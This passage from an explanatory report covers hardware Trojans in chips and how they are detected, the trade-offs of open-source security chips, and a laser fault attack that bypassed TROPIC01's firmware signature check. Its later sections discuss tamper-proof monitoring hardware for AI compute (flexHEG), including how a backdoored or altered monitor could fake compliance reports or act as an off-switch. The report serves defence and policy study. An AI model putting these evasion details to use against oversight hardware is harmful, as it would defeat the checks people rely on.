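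Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) used the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* to find which replacements are hardest to see. They compared the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots, and averaged up to 50 examples of each cell type to reduce noise. The 28 nm library (the foundry's collection of cells) contained five pairs with different functions but matching via patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries contained one each. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal through and one that inverts it.

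Better microscopes would not reliably solve this problem, because the cells are so similar. To show the possible harm, Dorschel and colleagues altered the layouts of an open-source processor so that it would let any program run with full privileges. This required changing three cells in the 65 nm version and two in the 28 nm version. They simulated the original designs but did not manufacture the altered ones.

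A designer can leave the lookalike cells out of the layout, so that a saboteur cannot swap cells unnoticed. Avoiding nine types of cell in the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. The designer can publish the list of banned cells, because the defence works even if the saboteur knows what is on it.

Dorschel and colleagues also improved the detection software. The new version found all six replaced cells in every generation when tested on the original 2023 changes, including the three that the earlier software had missed. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software often misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias.

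These tests covered only added or replaced cells. A foundry that altered the chemical treatment of individual transistors could change their behaviour without changing the visible layout. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across an entire chip.

### How many chips to destroy

Preparing a chip for the electron microscope destroys it, so an inspector can examine only a sample. If a share *p* of a large batch contains a Trojan, the chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is

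(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the chips are altered, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if a perfect test finds nothing wrong with 300 chips, the inspector can rule out a share of 1% or more with about 95% confidence. The next table gives the sample size needed for other shares, and the number of altered chips each share represents in a batch of one million.

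| Share to exclude with 95% confidence | Chips that must all pass | Altered chips in the batch at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

Sampling works best against a saboteur who changes the masks. If the change affects every chip, inspecting one chip well is enough to find it. But a mask may carry several copies of the chip, and a saboteur could alter only one. If the mask carried 20 copies, 5% of the chips would contain the Trojan, and a sample of 59 would probably include at least one.

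The method is much weaker against someone who swaps a few chips during packaging or delivery. A bank that wants to know whether its one HSM is genuine learns little from tests on other chips, because even a batch that passes could contain thousands of altered ones. The calculation is also valid only if the inspector, rather than the foundry, chooses the sample.

A less reliable test requires more samples. If the test misses half of the altered chips it examines, a batch in which 1% of the chips are altered has a 22% chance of passing 300 tests, and the inspector needs 598 to regain 95% confidence. Even for small chips, imaging 300 at 36 hours each would keep one microscope busy for 450 days.

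### Looking through the back of a chip

Huang's infrared method does not destroy the chip, so a customer can examine the one he will use. Silicon is transparent at wavelengths just beyond what people can see, and an ordinary camera sensor can still detect some of that light. Huang removed the infrared-blocking filter from a camera, shone infrared light through the back of a chip and photographed the reflections from the lowest metal layers. The sensor receives only about a hundredth of the usual signal, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

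The chip can stay on its circuit board if its package leaves the back of the silicon exposed. Many mobile devices and many larger processors use such packages.

| Feature | What the infrared image shows |
|---|---|
| Memory blocks, converters and input/output circuits | Their number, position and approximate size |
| Rows and columns of a memory block | Their number, to within a few |
| Areas of ordinary logic | Texture and brightness, which vary with the types of gate and the density of the wiring |
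| Individual logic gates | Too small to make out |
| Chemical changes to transistors | Nothing |

Huang's sharpest images had a resolution of about 1.1 micrometres per pixel, while a typical gate on a 28 nm chip is only about 0.8 micrometres tall. The method can therefore reveal a substitute chip or a large added circuit, but not the two-cell change that Dorschel and colleagues designed. X-rays can show the pattern of transistors without damaging the chip, but Huang notes that this requires a light source the size of a building.

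Huang suggests combining infrared inspection with a self-test to cover the smaller features. The chip could compute a checksum from many of its internal signals. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the correct checksum, and if the test drew on enough signals, that circuitry would be large enough to see. Huang roughly estimates that a few bits of stored state would be enough for a 28 nm chip. He proposed this combination without testing it against a real Trojan.

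The mesh and potting compound that keep attackers out of the example device also block infrared inspection. Huang designed the method for people who want to manage their own keys and trust no vendor, and he acknowledges that makers who distrust their users put tamper protection ahead of inspection. For a sealed device, somebody has to inspect the chip before the maker closes the enclosure, and the customer has to trust that nobody changed it afterwards.

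### Whether an open design also helps a saboteur

Baehr and colleagues conclude that publishing a chip's source code makes sabotage at the foundry considerably easier. The foundry can extract the netlist from the layout it already has, but it still has to work out what each group of gates does, and reverse-engineering software makes mistakes at this stage. With the source code, the foundry can check and correct the software's results, then find a suitable place for a Trojan. If only part of the chip is open, a saboteur can concentrate on that part.

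They also find that publication greatly reduces the risk of a Trojan in a component the designer gets from someone else, because the designer and other users can examine the code. Rekhi and colleagues rank such Trojans as the more serious threat. Comparing a chip with its layout would not catch one, because the layout would contain it too.

Publishing the layout gives the foundry no new information, but it lets outsiders make the comparison that Puschner and colleagues made. Huang also expects infrared inspection to work best on open designs, since someone inspecting a closed chip does not know what to look for. The main drawback is that an attacker who buys the finished device no longer has to photograph the chip and trace its circuits.

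A maker could give attackers less help by releasing only part of the layout. The 2023 comparison used the position and label of each cell, and took its reference images from the chip. A file with the positions and labels but no wiring would let an inspector look for added and replaced cells, while an attacker would still have to do much of the tracing. But it would not help the inspector find a Trojan made only by changing the wires.

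A contracted laboratory could check the wiring too, if the maker gave it the full layout in confidence. Customers would have to trust the laboratory's findings, although they could use the partial file to have a second laboratory repeat the cell comparison on samples they had bought themselves. If a chip's users fear the foundry more than thieves, publishing the full layout is the better choice, because the foundry already has it and the inspectors need it.

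## What open-source security chips publish and what they withhold

The companies behind today's open-source security chips publish the source code for most of the digital circuits, but they keep other parts closed and do not publish full layouts. A buyer therefore learns less from the label "open source" on a chip than on a program. Ferris works for lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains the OpenTitan chip design, and he favours openness. But he writes in *The 150-Year-Old Principle at the Root of Secure Silicon and Software* (2024) that a fully open commercial chip is currently impossible, whereas a program can often be entirely open. Chips also take years to design instead of months, mostly require expensive proprietary tools, and often cannot be repaired after sale.

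### The layers that can be open

| Layer | What it contains | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The chip's functions, commands and stages of life | Look for mistakes in the protocols |
| Logic description | Source code for the digital circuits | Simulate the chip and look for logical errors |
| Firmware | The programs the chip runs, including permanent start-up code | Look for software bugs |
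| Layout | The shape and position of every part | Compare it with a finished chip |
| Process kit | The foundry's design rules and ready-made cells | Turn a logic description into a layout the foundry can make |
| Analogue circuits | Random-number generator, power supplies and tamper sensors | Judge what the sensors would miss |
| Test reports | The attacks that testers tried, and the results | See which weaknesses remain |

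Foundries usually supply the process kit under a non-disclosure agreement. A layout contains cells from the kit, so a designer who has signed the agreement cannot publish the layout either.

A German research project tried to open as many layers as possible. In *Evaluating an open-source hardware approach from HDL to GDS*, Henkes, Reith and colleagues describe a prototype security chip designed with open tools from the source code down to the layout. They made the first versions with a closed process kit while developing an open one, and still needed commercial software for a few steps, such as the final layout check.

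The prototype lacks a trustworthy random-number generator and memory that keeps its contents without power, because the researchers found no suitable open components. A security chip normally needs the generator to create a key and the memory to store it. Commercial makers license closed components instead, so the closed parts of an "open" chip are often the ones that handle its secrets most directly.

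### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a root of trust, a chip that checks that a device runs only authorised software. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that the first version, made by Nuvoton, was on sale inside Chromebooks. Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year and had begun work on a second generation.

OpenTitan publishes its specification, logic description, firmware and tests, more than 40,000 of which run every night. A buyer can take over ownership of the chip and set its update schedule. Other designers are adapting OpenTitan's circuits for Caliptra, a root of trust that can be built into data-centre processors. Caliptra can benefit from the earlier reviews of those circuits, but it would also inherit any flaw the reviewers missed.

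Some of OpenTitan is closed. The controller for its one-time memory, which stores the chip's secrets, has an open part and a closed part, according to a copy of OpenTitan's documentation in the repository of Google's Open Se Cura project. A separate analogue block contains the clocks, random-number generators and sensors that detect physical attacks. OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification* explains how the rest of the chip communicates with this block. Ferris notes that open chip projects have generally put less effort into opening analogue circuits and process kits than into opening architecture, digital logic and firmware.

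The German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips of OpenTitan. According to its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, the testers assumed a very capable attacker with physical access. They tried side-channel attacks, which infer keys from a chip's power use or emissions, and fault attacks, which use a laser or electromagnetic pulse to make a chip malfunction. Fraunhofer AISEC says on its page about the evaluator Nisha Jacob Kabakci that the work led to several hardening measures for future production runs.

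The published account does not name the weaknesses the testers found or estimate what an attack would cost. The certificate it mentions at EAL7, the highest Common Criteria level, covers the laboratory's site, not the chip. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* describes the institute as the project's security testing partner, so the institute is not a complete outsider. However, the catalogue of side-channel and fault tests is public, so a laboratory with no connection to the project could repeat the tests, which is rarely possible with a closed chip.

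### A public method with a replaceable value

OpenTitan's logic description has places for random values that become part of the circuit. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* lists several of these values, including a key that scrambles the secrets in the one-time memory and a token that unlocks a new chip for the first step in its life cycle.

Whoever orders the chips has to generate new values before sending the design to the foundry. The public code includes a default seed for generating them, and a note in capital letters above the seed in Schaffner's *Add support for generating random netlist constants* warns engineers to replace it. If a manufacturer forgot to replace the seed, anyone could work out its scrambling key from the published code.

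Letting everyone review the method while the manufacturer keeps the values secret falls between hiding a design and giving each device its own key. The documentation does not explicitly tell the manufacturer to keep the values secret, but generating new ones would achieve little if it then published them. Another company that made its own version would use different values, so a leak from one manufacturer would not expose the other's chips.

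Every chip in a version has the same values, so they are still shared secrets. The foundry receives them in the layout, and an attacker may be able to recover them by photographing and tracing the circuit. The manufacturer can replace them only in the next version.

If OpenTitan's scrambling key leaked, it would do less harm than a leak of the shared key in Keystone's wallets, which was all a counterfeiter needed. An attacker with the scrambling key would still have to read the scrambled secrets out of each chip's memory. Keeping the key secret, like keeping a design secret, therefore adds only to the one-time work of devising an attack, but a manufacturer can change a random value much more easily than a design.

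### TROPIC01 and Cramium

TROPIC01, from the Prague company Tropic Square, is a secure element, a small chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations for a larger device. It has been in production since 2025, and Trezor uses one in its Safe 7 cryptocurrency wallet. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01* (2025) lists detectors for laser light, electromagnetic pulses, abnormal temperatures and voltage disturbances, along with an active shield, which works like a mesh on the chip itself.

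Tropic Square publishes the logic description and most of the firmware, with links in its *Resource library*. According to its *FAQs*, the foundry's technology, the standard cells, the memories, the random-number generator and the physical unclonable function (PUF) remain closed. The company licenses many of these from other companies.

Tropic Square also keeps the positions of the laser and electromagnetic detectors secret, calling them "critical design details". In the same answer, it says that publishing the design does not harm the chip's security. The two statements are compatible if the second refers to the source code rather than the physical layout. An attacker can't learn from the source code which areas of the chip the detectors fail to cover, but might learn this from a map of the detectors.

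Buyers cannot be sure that the published files describe the chip they have. Tropic Square warns in its *License* that it can't guarantee its repositories will always match its products. Huang suggests checks that someone with the logic description could run on a real chip. One is to feed random inputs to both the chip and a simulation and compare the results. Another is to run part of the chip faster and faster until it fails, since hidden circuitry would change its timing. These checks can't rule out a Trojan, but they limit what a saboteur could add unnoticed.

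Huang proposed them on his blog, bunnie studios, when he explained why he had agreed to advise Cramium, a startup planning its own secure element. Cramium intended to publish the logic of an open processor core and the cryptographic circuits. It would not publish the layout, a second processor core from ARM, or the ARM-generated circuitry connecting the chip's parts. Huang called the closed connecting circuitry the biggest red flag in the plan.

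| | OpenTitan | TROPIC01 | Cramium's chip, as planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic description | Open, except part of the one-time memory | Open, except licensed components | Open for one processor core and the cryptographic circuits |
| Firmware | Open | Open, except the main processor's start-up code | Open |
| Layout and process kit | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Analogue circuits and sensors | Interfaces published | Mostly closed, with detector positions secret | Partly closed |
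| Test results | Public tests, but only a summary of the laboratory's findings | Attack report published, with details of a second flaw withheld | Public tests planned |
| Production | In Chromebooks since 2026 | Since 2025, including in a Trezor wallet | Planned on a 22 nm process |
| Physical attacks considered | Side-channel and fault attacks | Laser, electromagnetic, voltage and temperature attacks | Side-channel attacks and direct readout |

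Tropic Square's FAQs do not cite a certificate for TROPIC01. Its *Security Through Transparency* (2025) argues that Common Criteria certification gives no absolute guarantee and often fails to establish whether a product suits a particular use. The company instead encourages outsiders to attack the chip, and one team soon succeeded.

### What outsiders found in TROPIC01

Tropic Square supplied samples of the TROPIC01 chip to Donjon, the security laboratory of Ledger, a wallet maker that competes with Trezor. Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element* reports that disturbing the chip with a laser made it accept and run firmware with an invalid signature.

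| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 December 2025 | Donjon starts work |
| 26 January 2026 | First successful attack |
| 27 January | Donjon informs Tropic Square |
| 21 April | Donjon receives chips with a proposed countermeasure |
| 6 May | Donjon reports its test results: the attack still works |
| 3 June | Both sides publish |
| Late 2026 | Planned delivery of corrected chips |
| Spring 2027 | Planned publication of the details of a second flaw |

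The published code helped the researchers attack the chip. It includes the routine that checks signatures at start-up, and reading that routine led them to suspect that a single fault might defeat the check. Tropic Square had repeated a similar comparison elsewhere in its firmware to guard against faults, but had not repeated this one. A reviewer with no laboratory could have noticed the difference before production, when the company could still have changed the code.

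Keeping the detectors' positions secret did not prevent the attack. The researchers first worked on samples that let them switch the detectors off. They then tried a new chip with the detectors on and found that they could still attack some places without triggering an alarm. A thief would have to buy ordinary chips and search with the detectors on, so the case doesn't show how much work the secrecy would have added. European smartcard evaluators give makers credit for controlling such samples because they make attacks easier.

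Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) puts the cost of the laboratory equipment needed for the attack at more than €30,000. An attacker also needs expertise and possession of the device, and has to open the chip's package. After preparation, the attack took the researchers about an hour on average.

Donjon then spent a month trying to reach the secrets behind a separate mechanism, which limits how many times someone can guess a wallet's PIN. It failed, and concluded that the protection was in the hardware, beyond the reach of any firmware. Tropic Square's own engineers investigated further and found a weakness. The company told Donjon that the weakness existed, but not what it was. Donjon looked again and found a way to defeat the mechanism completely.

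Donjon might have succeeded anyway with more time. But knowing that a weakness existed persuaded a skilled team to resume a search it had given up, which suggests that even one line of an evaluation report can be valuable to an attacker. The episode also shows that publishing a design doesn't make outsiders as well informed as the people who created it. The engineers found the deeper flaw first, using what Tropic Square called their "internal architectural expertise".

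All the production chips in use have the first flaw, according to Tropic Square's *Potential Bypass of Firmware Verification by Laser Fault Injection* (2026). Forged firmware could read users' data and private keys from a chip. The faulty start-up code cannot be changed, so the company could only advise customers to disable the mode that lets chips accept updates. This forces the attacker to defeat an extra check, but Donjon could still complete the attack in under an hour. The effect on a finished product depends on what else protects it. Trezor says the flaw cannot expose the PIN, funds or backup in its Safe 7 wallet, and its chief executive attributes the wallet's protection to layers from several vendors.

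Tropic Square plans to withhold the details of the second flaw until a few months after corrected chips are due. This is a limited form of design secrecy, covering one evaluation finding for a set time. But older chips may still be in use when the details come out, and no update can change their hardware.

### Why makers keep designs closed

A maker that wants to publish everything may have promised its foundry not to. Huang wrote that open process kits supported only less complex chips, at 90 to 180 nm, while Cramium wanted the smaller circuits of a 22 nm process. A commenter on his post objected that trust matters more than performance in a secure element, and that a full set of masks for a 180 nm process costs less than $90,000.

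Huang replied that the older process would need far more silicon for the same functions, which might make each chip 40 times as expensive. He gave a hypothetical example of a $200 chip that buyers could verify down to the transistors and a $5 chip that they could verify only down to the logic description. The cheaper chip would sell much better. He guessed that 99.99% of users would still choose a cheap chip if the only one available were completely closed. He therefore considered a partly open chip worth having.

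The cost of failure also discouraged Cramium from relying on open components. Producing the first chips would cost more than $20 million, and a serious bug in the processor could waste all of it. The company included both an ARM core, which had already worked in millions of products, and the open core, which had no warranty. Huang accepted this because he expected that refusing would leave the market to closed designs.

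Companies also withhold designs because they fear copying. Tropic Square believes that makers of closed chips mainly want to protect their intellectual property from competitors. It is less worried about its own design, because a competitor couldn't make a working chip from the published files alone. The competitor would also need the licensed components, the foundry's technology and a lot of money. This reasoning depends on some layers remaining closed, so it wouldn't apply to a company that opened all of them. Huang adds that most startups in this business hope to be bought by a larger company, and a buyer will pay less for a design that anyone can have for free.

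Makers also worry about liability. Traditional secure elements usually have firmware that can't be updated, so a flaw can cost the maker tens of millions of dollars in recalls and damages. Huang thinks this gives the maker little reason to help anyone find flaws. He expected Cramium's updatable firmware to make recalls less likely. TROPIC01 also has updatable firmware, but its first flaw was in the part that updates cannot change.

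Certification also rewards secrecy. ENISA's draft smartcard rules give points for a hidden design, and the maker of an open chip has to make up for those points elsewhere. But if an open chip gets a high rating, customers know that the rating didn't depend on keeping the published parts secret.

Huang still thinks secrecy makes sense when even a short delay can save lives, when the owner controls who gets the hardware, and when losing a secret is better than letting someone discover it. Military equipment usually meets all three conditions, but bank cards and phones do not, because their makers sell them to anyone and the secrets inside can stay valuable for years.

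Huang's main argument for partial openness is that people worry most about the rarest attacks. Users' mistakes, badly designed protocols and software bugs are common, and attackers can often exploit them remotely. Reading a key out of the silicon requires possession of the chip and expensive equipment. Publishing the firmware and logic therefore lets outsiders review the layers with the most flaws, even if the layout stays closed. This is Huang's judgement from experience, and he doesn't count attacks of each kind. His argument is less reassuring when the owner is the likely attacker, as with a chip that must carry out checks for a rival state, because the owner already has the chip.

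### What an open design changes in the argument for secrecy

The case for secrecy depends on attackers needing effort to work out the design. An open chip spares them that effort for its published layers, and TROPIC01 shows that this can matter in practice. Attackers must still work out the unpublished layout and deal with sensors whose positions they don't know.

Secrecy also looks more attractive if few honest researchers would examine a published design. Some do examine open designs, especially when they can do the work at a desk. Henkes and colleagues used mathematical methods to check the open processor core VexRiscv and found several bugs, some already known, which developers have since fixed. Cramium planned to use the same core, so a check by one project could benefit another for free. Physical testing still needs a laboratory. Donjon already had one, and its parent company had a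 commercial interest in how well secure elements work.

Publishing the design does not make silicon easier to repair, and it does not give a physical barrier the equivalent of a longer encryption key. It also lets strangers contribute to the code, which creates a new risk. Ferris gives the example of XZ Utils, a set of open-source compression tools in which a contributor planted a backdoor. He recommends relying on projects with enough money and staff to review contributions carefully. A public list of known bugs can also help attackers exploit those bugs before the developers fix them.

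We don't know whether open chips have fewer exploitable flaws than closed ones. Bellemare suggests that a larger community might leave an open design with fewer bugs over time, but offers no data. Comparing TROPIC01 with the closed Infineon chips doesn't answer the question either. TROPIC01's flaw came to light within about a year of its launch, while Infineon's EUCLEAK flaw lasted for 14 years. But Tropic Square had invited a well-equipped laboratory to attack its chip and provided special samples, and nobody knows how many people had seriously examined the Infineon library before Roche did.

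A fair test of how much design files help an attacker would give several laboratories the same budget to attack similar chips, with the files for half of the attempts and without them for the rest. None of the projects described here has reported such a test. Measuring the effect of years of public review would require a longer study that followed open and closed products from their release and counted both the attempted attacks and the flaws found.

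## When the inspected party must trust the device too

Suppose a state owns a large AI data centre, and a rival state relies on the chips inside to report how the owner uses them. The owner fears that the chips will also leak secrets to the rival, or that the rival can switch them off. The rival fears that the owner has altered the chips to send false reports. A bank has much less to worry about with its HSM, because both the bank and the maker want the keys to stay safe.

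This conflict provides an argument for open designs that doesn't depend on outsiders finding flaws:

1. A hidden design can conceal a backdoor, which is a secret way to read or control the device.
2. A party that can't rule out a backdoor will refuse the device or discount its reports.
3. A device with a hidden design therefore fails at its purpose, even if nobody can break it.

### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

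Arms-control researchers faced this problem long before it came up for AI chips. An inspector can check that an object is a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation, but detailed measurements reveal how the warhead works. An information barrier is a measuring device that keeps the data inside and shows only a green or red light. The host must be sure that the device doesn't store or transmit the measurements, and the inspector that no hidden signal can make it show green for a dummy. Both sides therefore need to examine the same equipment, and neither will want to leave the other alone with it afterwards.

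Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), proposed building the barrier around the 6502, a 1970s processor used in the Apple II home computer. It has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an optical microscope. Its makers also had no reason to expect anyone to use it to inspect warheads, so they are unlikely to have planted a backdoor for that purpose. Publishing a new processor's design can't give the same assurance.

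In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya considers the wider effort a failure. After three decades, researchers still have no accepted way to prove that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities.

Old processors are also far too slow to monitor AI chips. Petrie and Aarne would like the monitoring processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in Nvidia's Blackwell chip. Even a device that only records network traffic needs a complex signal processor to turn light in an optical fibre into bits, as Cankaya points out.

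### Whether publication rules out a backdoor

A published design can conceal a backdoor, just as a hidden one can. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) cites two American encryption standards that people suspected the National Security Agency of weakening. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating random numbers. Anyone could read its specification, but whoever chose two of its constants could have kept a secret that let them predict its output.

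The other was DES, an encryption algorithm from the 1970s. Critics distrusted its unexplained tables of numbers, which turned out to protect it against an attack that was not publicly known at the time. In both cases, reviewers could see the designers' choices but not the reasons for them.

Aarne and Petrie therefore want designers to justify each choice to experts from the other side. They expect this to work better for firmware and digital logic than for enclosures, because physical security is a less established science and harder to verify mathematically. They think rival states may have to design a new enclosure together. If one side proposed an odd gap in the mesh, the other could ask why and insist on an alternative.

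Even a perfect design doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so inspectors would still have to compare sample chips with the files.

### Discounting a report and refusing a device

A rival that suspects a backdoor can still give the device's reports some weight. Suppose the rival initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the owner is cheating. A sound device would expose a cheat 95% of the time and never raise a false alarm, while a device with a backdoor would always report that the owner is complying. The table shows what the rival should believe after a clean report. All the figures are illustrative.

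| Chance that the device has a backdoor | Chance that it would expose a cheat | Chance of cheating after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2% |
| 20% | 76% | 9% |
| 50% | 48% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 28% |

A 20% chance that a device has a backdoor makes its report less convincing but still useful. The report should count for less if the owner helped build the device, since a state that plans to cheat is more likely to have planted a backdoor. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, also expect imperfectly trusted devices to build some confidence when states combine them with other evidence, such as inspections and intelligence.

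The owner has more reason to refuse the device outright. If the rival has a secret off-switch, it could wait years and then use it once, in a crisis, to shut down the entire data centre. The owner can't reduce that danger by giving less weight to the device's reports.

### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. It also said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

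Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in a company blog post that chips should not have secret controls or kill switches, because hackers could exploit them too.

The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor, and Nvidia could not prove that there wasn't one to people who had not seen the full design. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20. But they also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so the case doesn't show how much the suspicion of a backdoor mattered.

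Members of the US Congress did introduce a bill of this kind, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. As introduced, it would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location before they could be exported, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Exporters would have to report diverted chips, and the Commerce Department would study whether to require further security mechanisms. According to the forecasting essay *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, the bill was still at an early stage around the beginning of 2026, and Nvidia already seemed to offer location verification as an option.

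O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that location verification could help owners show they have not passed their chips to banned users. They also suggest it could let someone deactivate chips found in countries under export controls. A Chinese buyer could therefore worry about future American chips even if the H20 had no backdoor.

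Publishing the design would let such a buyer see exactly what powers the United States had over the chip, but a buyer who objects to a foreign off-switch will still object to one whose design is public.

### How flexHEG would work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, are a proposal for a device that both sides could accept. David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original concept. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned Petrie and colleagues to develop it. The group doubts that the major powers could find a human inspector they would all trust with the details of their AI work, so it wants hardware to do the inspecting.

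Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a guarantee processor, a smaller chip that monitors the AI chip. In one version, everything entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls. The guarantee processor could count the calculations in a training run, combine its count with those from other chips and sign a statement that the total was below an agreed limit. The rival would learn that the owner had kept to the limit, but not the exact total or how the model works.

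The design of the guarantee processor and enclosure would be fully open. A separate processor makes this easier, because its makers can publish its design without revealing the AI chip's trade secrets. The AI chip's design can stay secret if the guarantee processor controls every route in and out of the chip.

Petrie and Aarne set three requirements for trust. The system must have no backdoors for surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders evade the checks. Third parties must also be able to verify that it works as expected.

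In the talk *flexHEG*, Davidad adds that the owner needs a device that no future firmware update can turn into a covert surveillance tool. The authority that sets the rules may block certain computations, but only under policies it has disclosed. The device should also work on a connection that carries data in but not out. For example, it could check its location using authenticated satellite signals without reporting that location.

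Petrie and colleagues would also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely. But the guarantee processor could still act as an off-switch by blocking a chip that had not installed a recent update, so they want several states to approve updates.

### Using processors from rival makers

Since publication can't exclude every backdoor, Aarne and Petrie also consider using two guarantee processors, one from each rival bloc. Both would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor could not produce a false report unless the other had a matching one. But either bloc could stop the chip by making its processor give a different output.

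With three processors and a majority vote, one faulty or malicious processor could neither falsify a report nor stop the chip. The blocs would then have to find a third maker that neither controlled.

This weakens the claim that a hidden design must fail. The blocs need a common specification, but each could keep its own processor's internal design secret, because the other bloc's processor checks its outputs. Both blocs would still need to trust the circuit that compares the outputs and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, and acknowledge that duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10%.

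Another option is to run the checks on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. According to Petrie and Aarne, its regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. The parties could also choose among different configurations that do the same job, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part of the chip to target.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares concentrating the checks in one guarantee processor with spreading enforcement circuits across the AI chip. The guarantee processor is easier to protect physically, but it is also a single point of failure.

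### Verifying past use and binding future use

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence may be enough for a state to prove that it has not trained a model above a certain size. But a state that promises not to train such a model in future may later leave the agreement openly and not care about leaving traces of tampering, so the chip also needs a tamper response that disables it.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why a secret cheat is easier to deter. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. If cheating would bring a gain of 10 and exposure a loss of 100, a detection chance of just over 10% is enough. The inspector only has to catch the cheat once, at any layer of detection and on any attempt.

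An attacker can practise in secret on copies of the equipment before attacking the original. Inspectors also can't tell from an alarm whether the cause was cheating, a software bug or a random hardware error. If they excuse too many alarms, a party can cheat and blame a malfunction, but if they treat every alarm as a violation, false alarms could destroy the agreement. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate alarms.

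The difference also affects how much an open design hurts the defender. For tamper evidence, the drawings directly help inspectors, who need to know what an undamaged enclosure looks like. For a promise about the future, the owner may become an adversary with the full design, thousands of chips and no reason to hide. Security then depends entirely on the enclosure, and no published test shows that an enclosure can resist a state.

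### Progress on prototypes

Work on flexHEG has gone more slowly than its supporters hoped. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) expected a concerted research effort to produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, flexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. But the essay found no active flexHEG projects around the beginning of 2026. Two startups, TamperSec and Earendil, were working on physical protection for computing hardware, but there was little public information about how secure their products were.

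Petrie and Aarne had wanted the full system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time to cover the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. The essay estimated that fully tamper-proof versions would take another three to seven years to develop, even with enough money and help from chipmakers.

Heat is one obstacle. The 4758's designers could seal it in a solid block, but Nvidia's B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so its enclosure must release heat while keeping attackers out. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path inside, or using a heat exchanger at the boundary. A larger enclosure around a whole rack would be easier to design, but one break-in would expose many chips, and technicians could not open it to replace a failed part.

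Money is another obstacle. An essay from IFP, an American think tank, argues that chip companies lack the incentives to build the technology themselves. It proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a mature prototype that industry could develop further. It also calls for the work to happen in the open, so that outsiders can test the design and come to trust it.

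### Showing the design only to the people who need it

The trust argument supports showing the design to the parties that rely on the device, but it doesn't by itself require publishing it. Two rival states could exchange design files in confidence, question each other's engineers and take apart randomly chosen samples. Petrie and colleagues describe this kind of review as a way to build trust in existing products before a better design is ready.

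The parties can already do something similar with software. Lawfare reports a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. The demonstration showed that they could agree on the code without revealing the data to one another, but not that rival states could agree on the hardware that runs it.

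Confidential disclosure keeps the design from thieves and terrorists but gives it to the rival state, which may be the most capable attacker. Secrecy therefore offers little further protection against the main threat.

If only the two rival states have the design files, one that finds a way to evade the checks may keep quiet and use it, especially if the same device monitors both sides. Independent researchers would not benefit from evading the checks, so they could report the flaw. Other countries that must rely on the device would also have to trust the two rivals not to conspire against them, unless they got the files too.

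A neutral reviewer could examine the design instead. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* recommends using neutral authorities to help verify chip production, where companies are reluctant to share information. A design reviewer doesn't need to see anyone's AI models, so this is less ambitious than the human inspector that Petrie and colleagues think the major powers could not agree on. But the states would have to trust that no intelligence agency had influenced the reviewer and that the reviewer was skilled enough to find a subtle backdoor, since a favourable report would not prove either.

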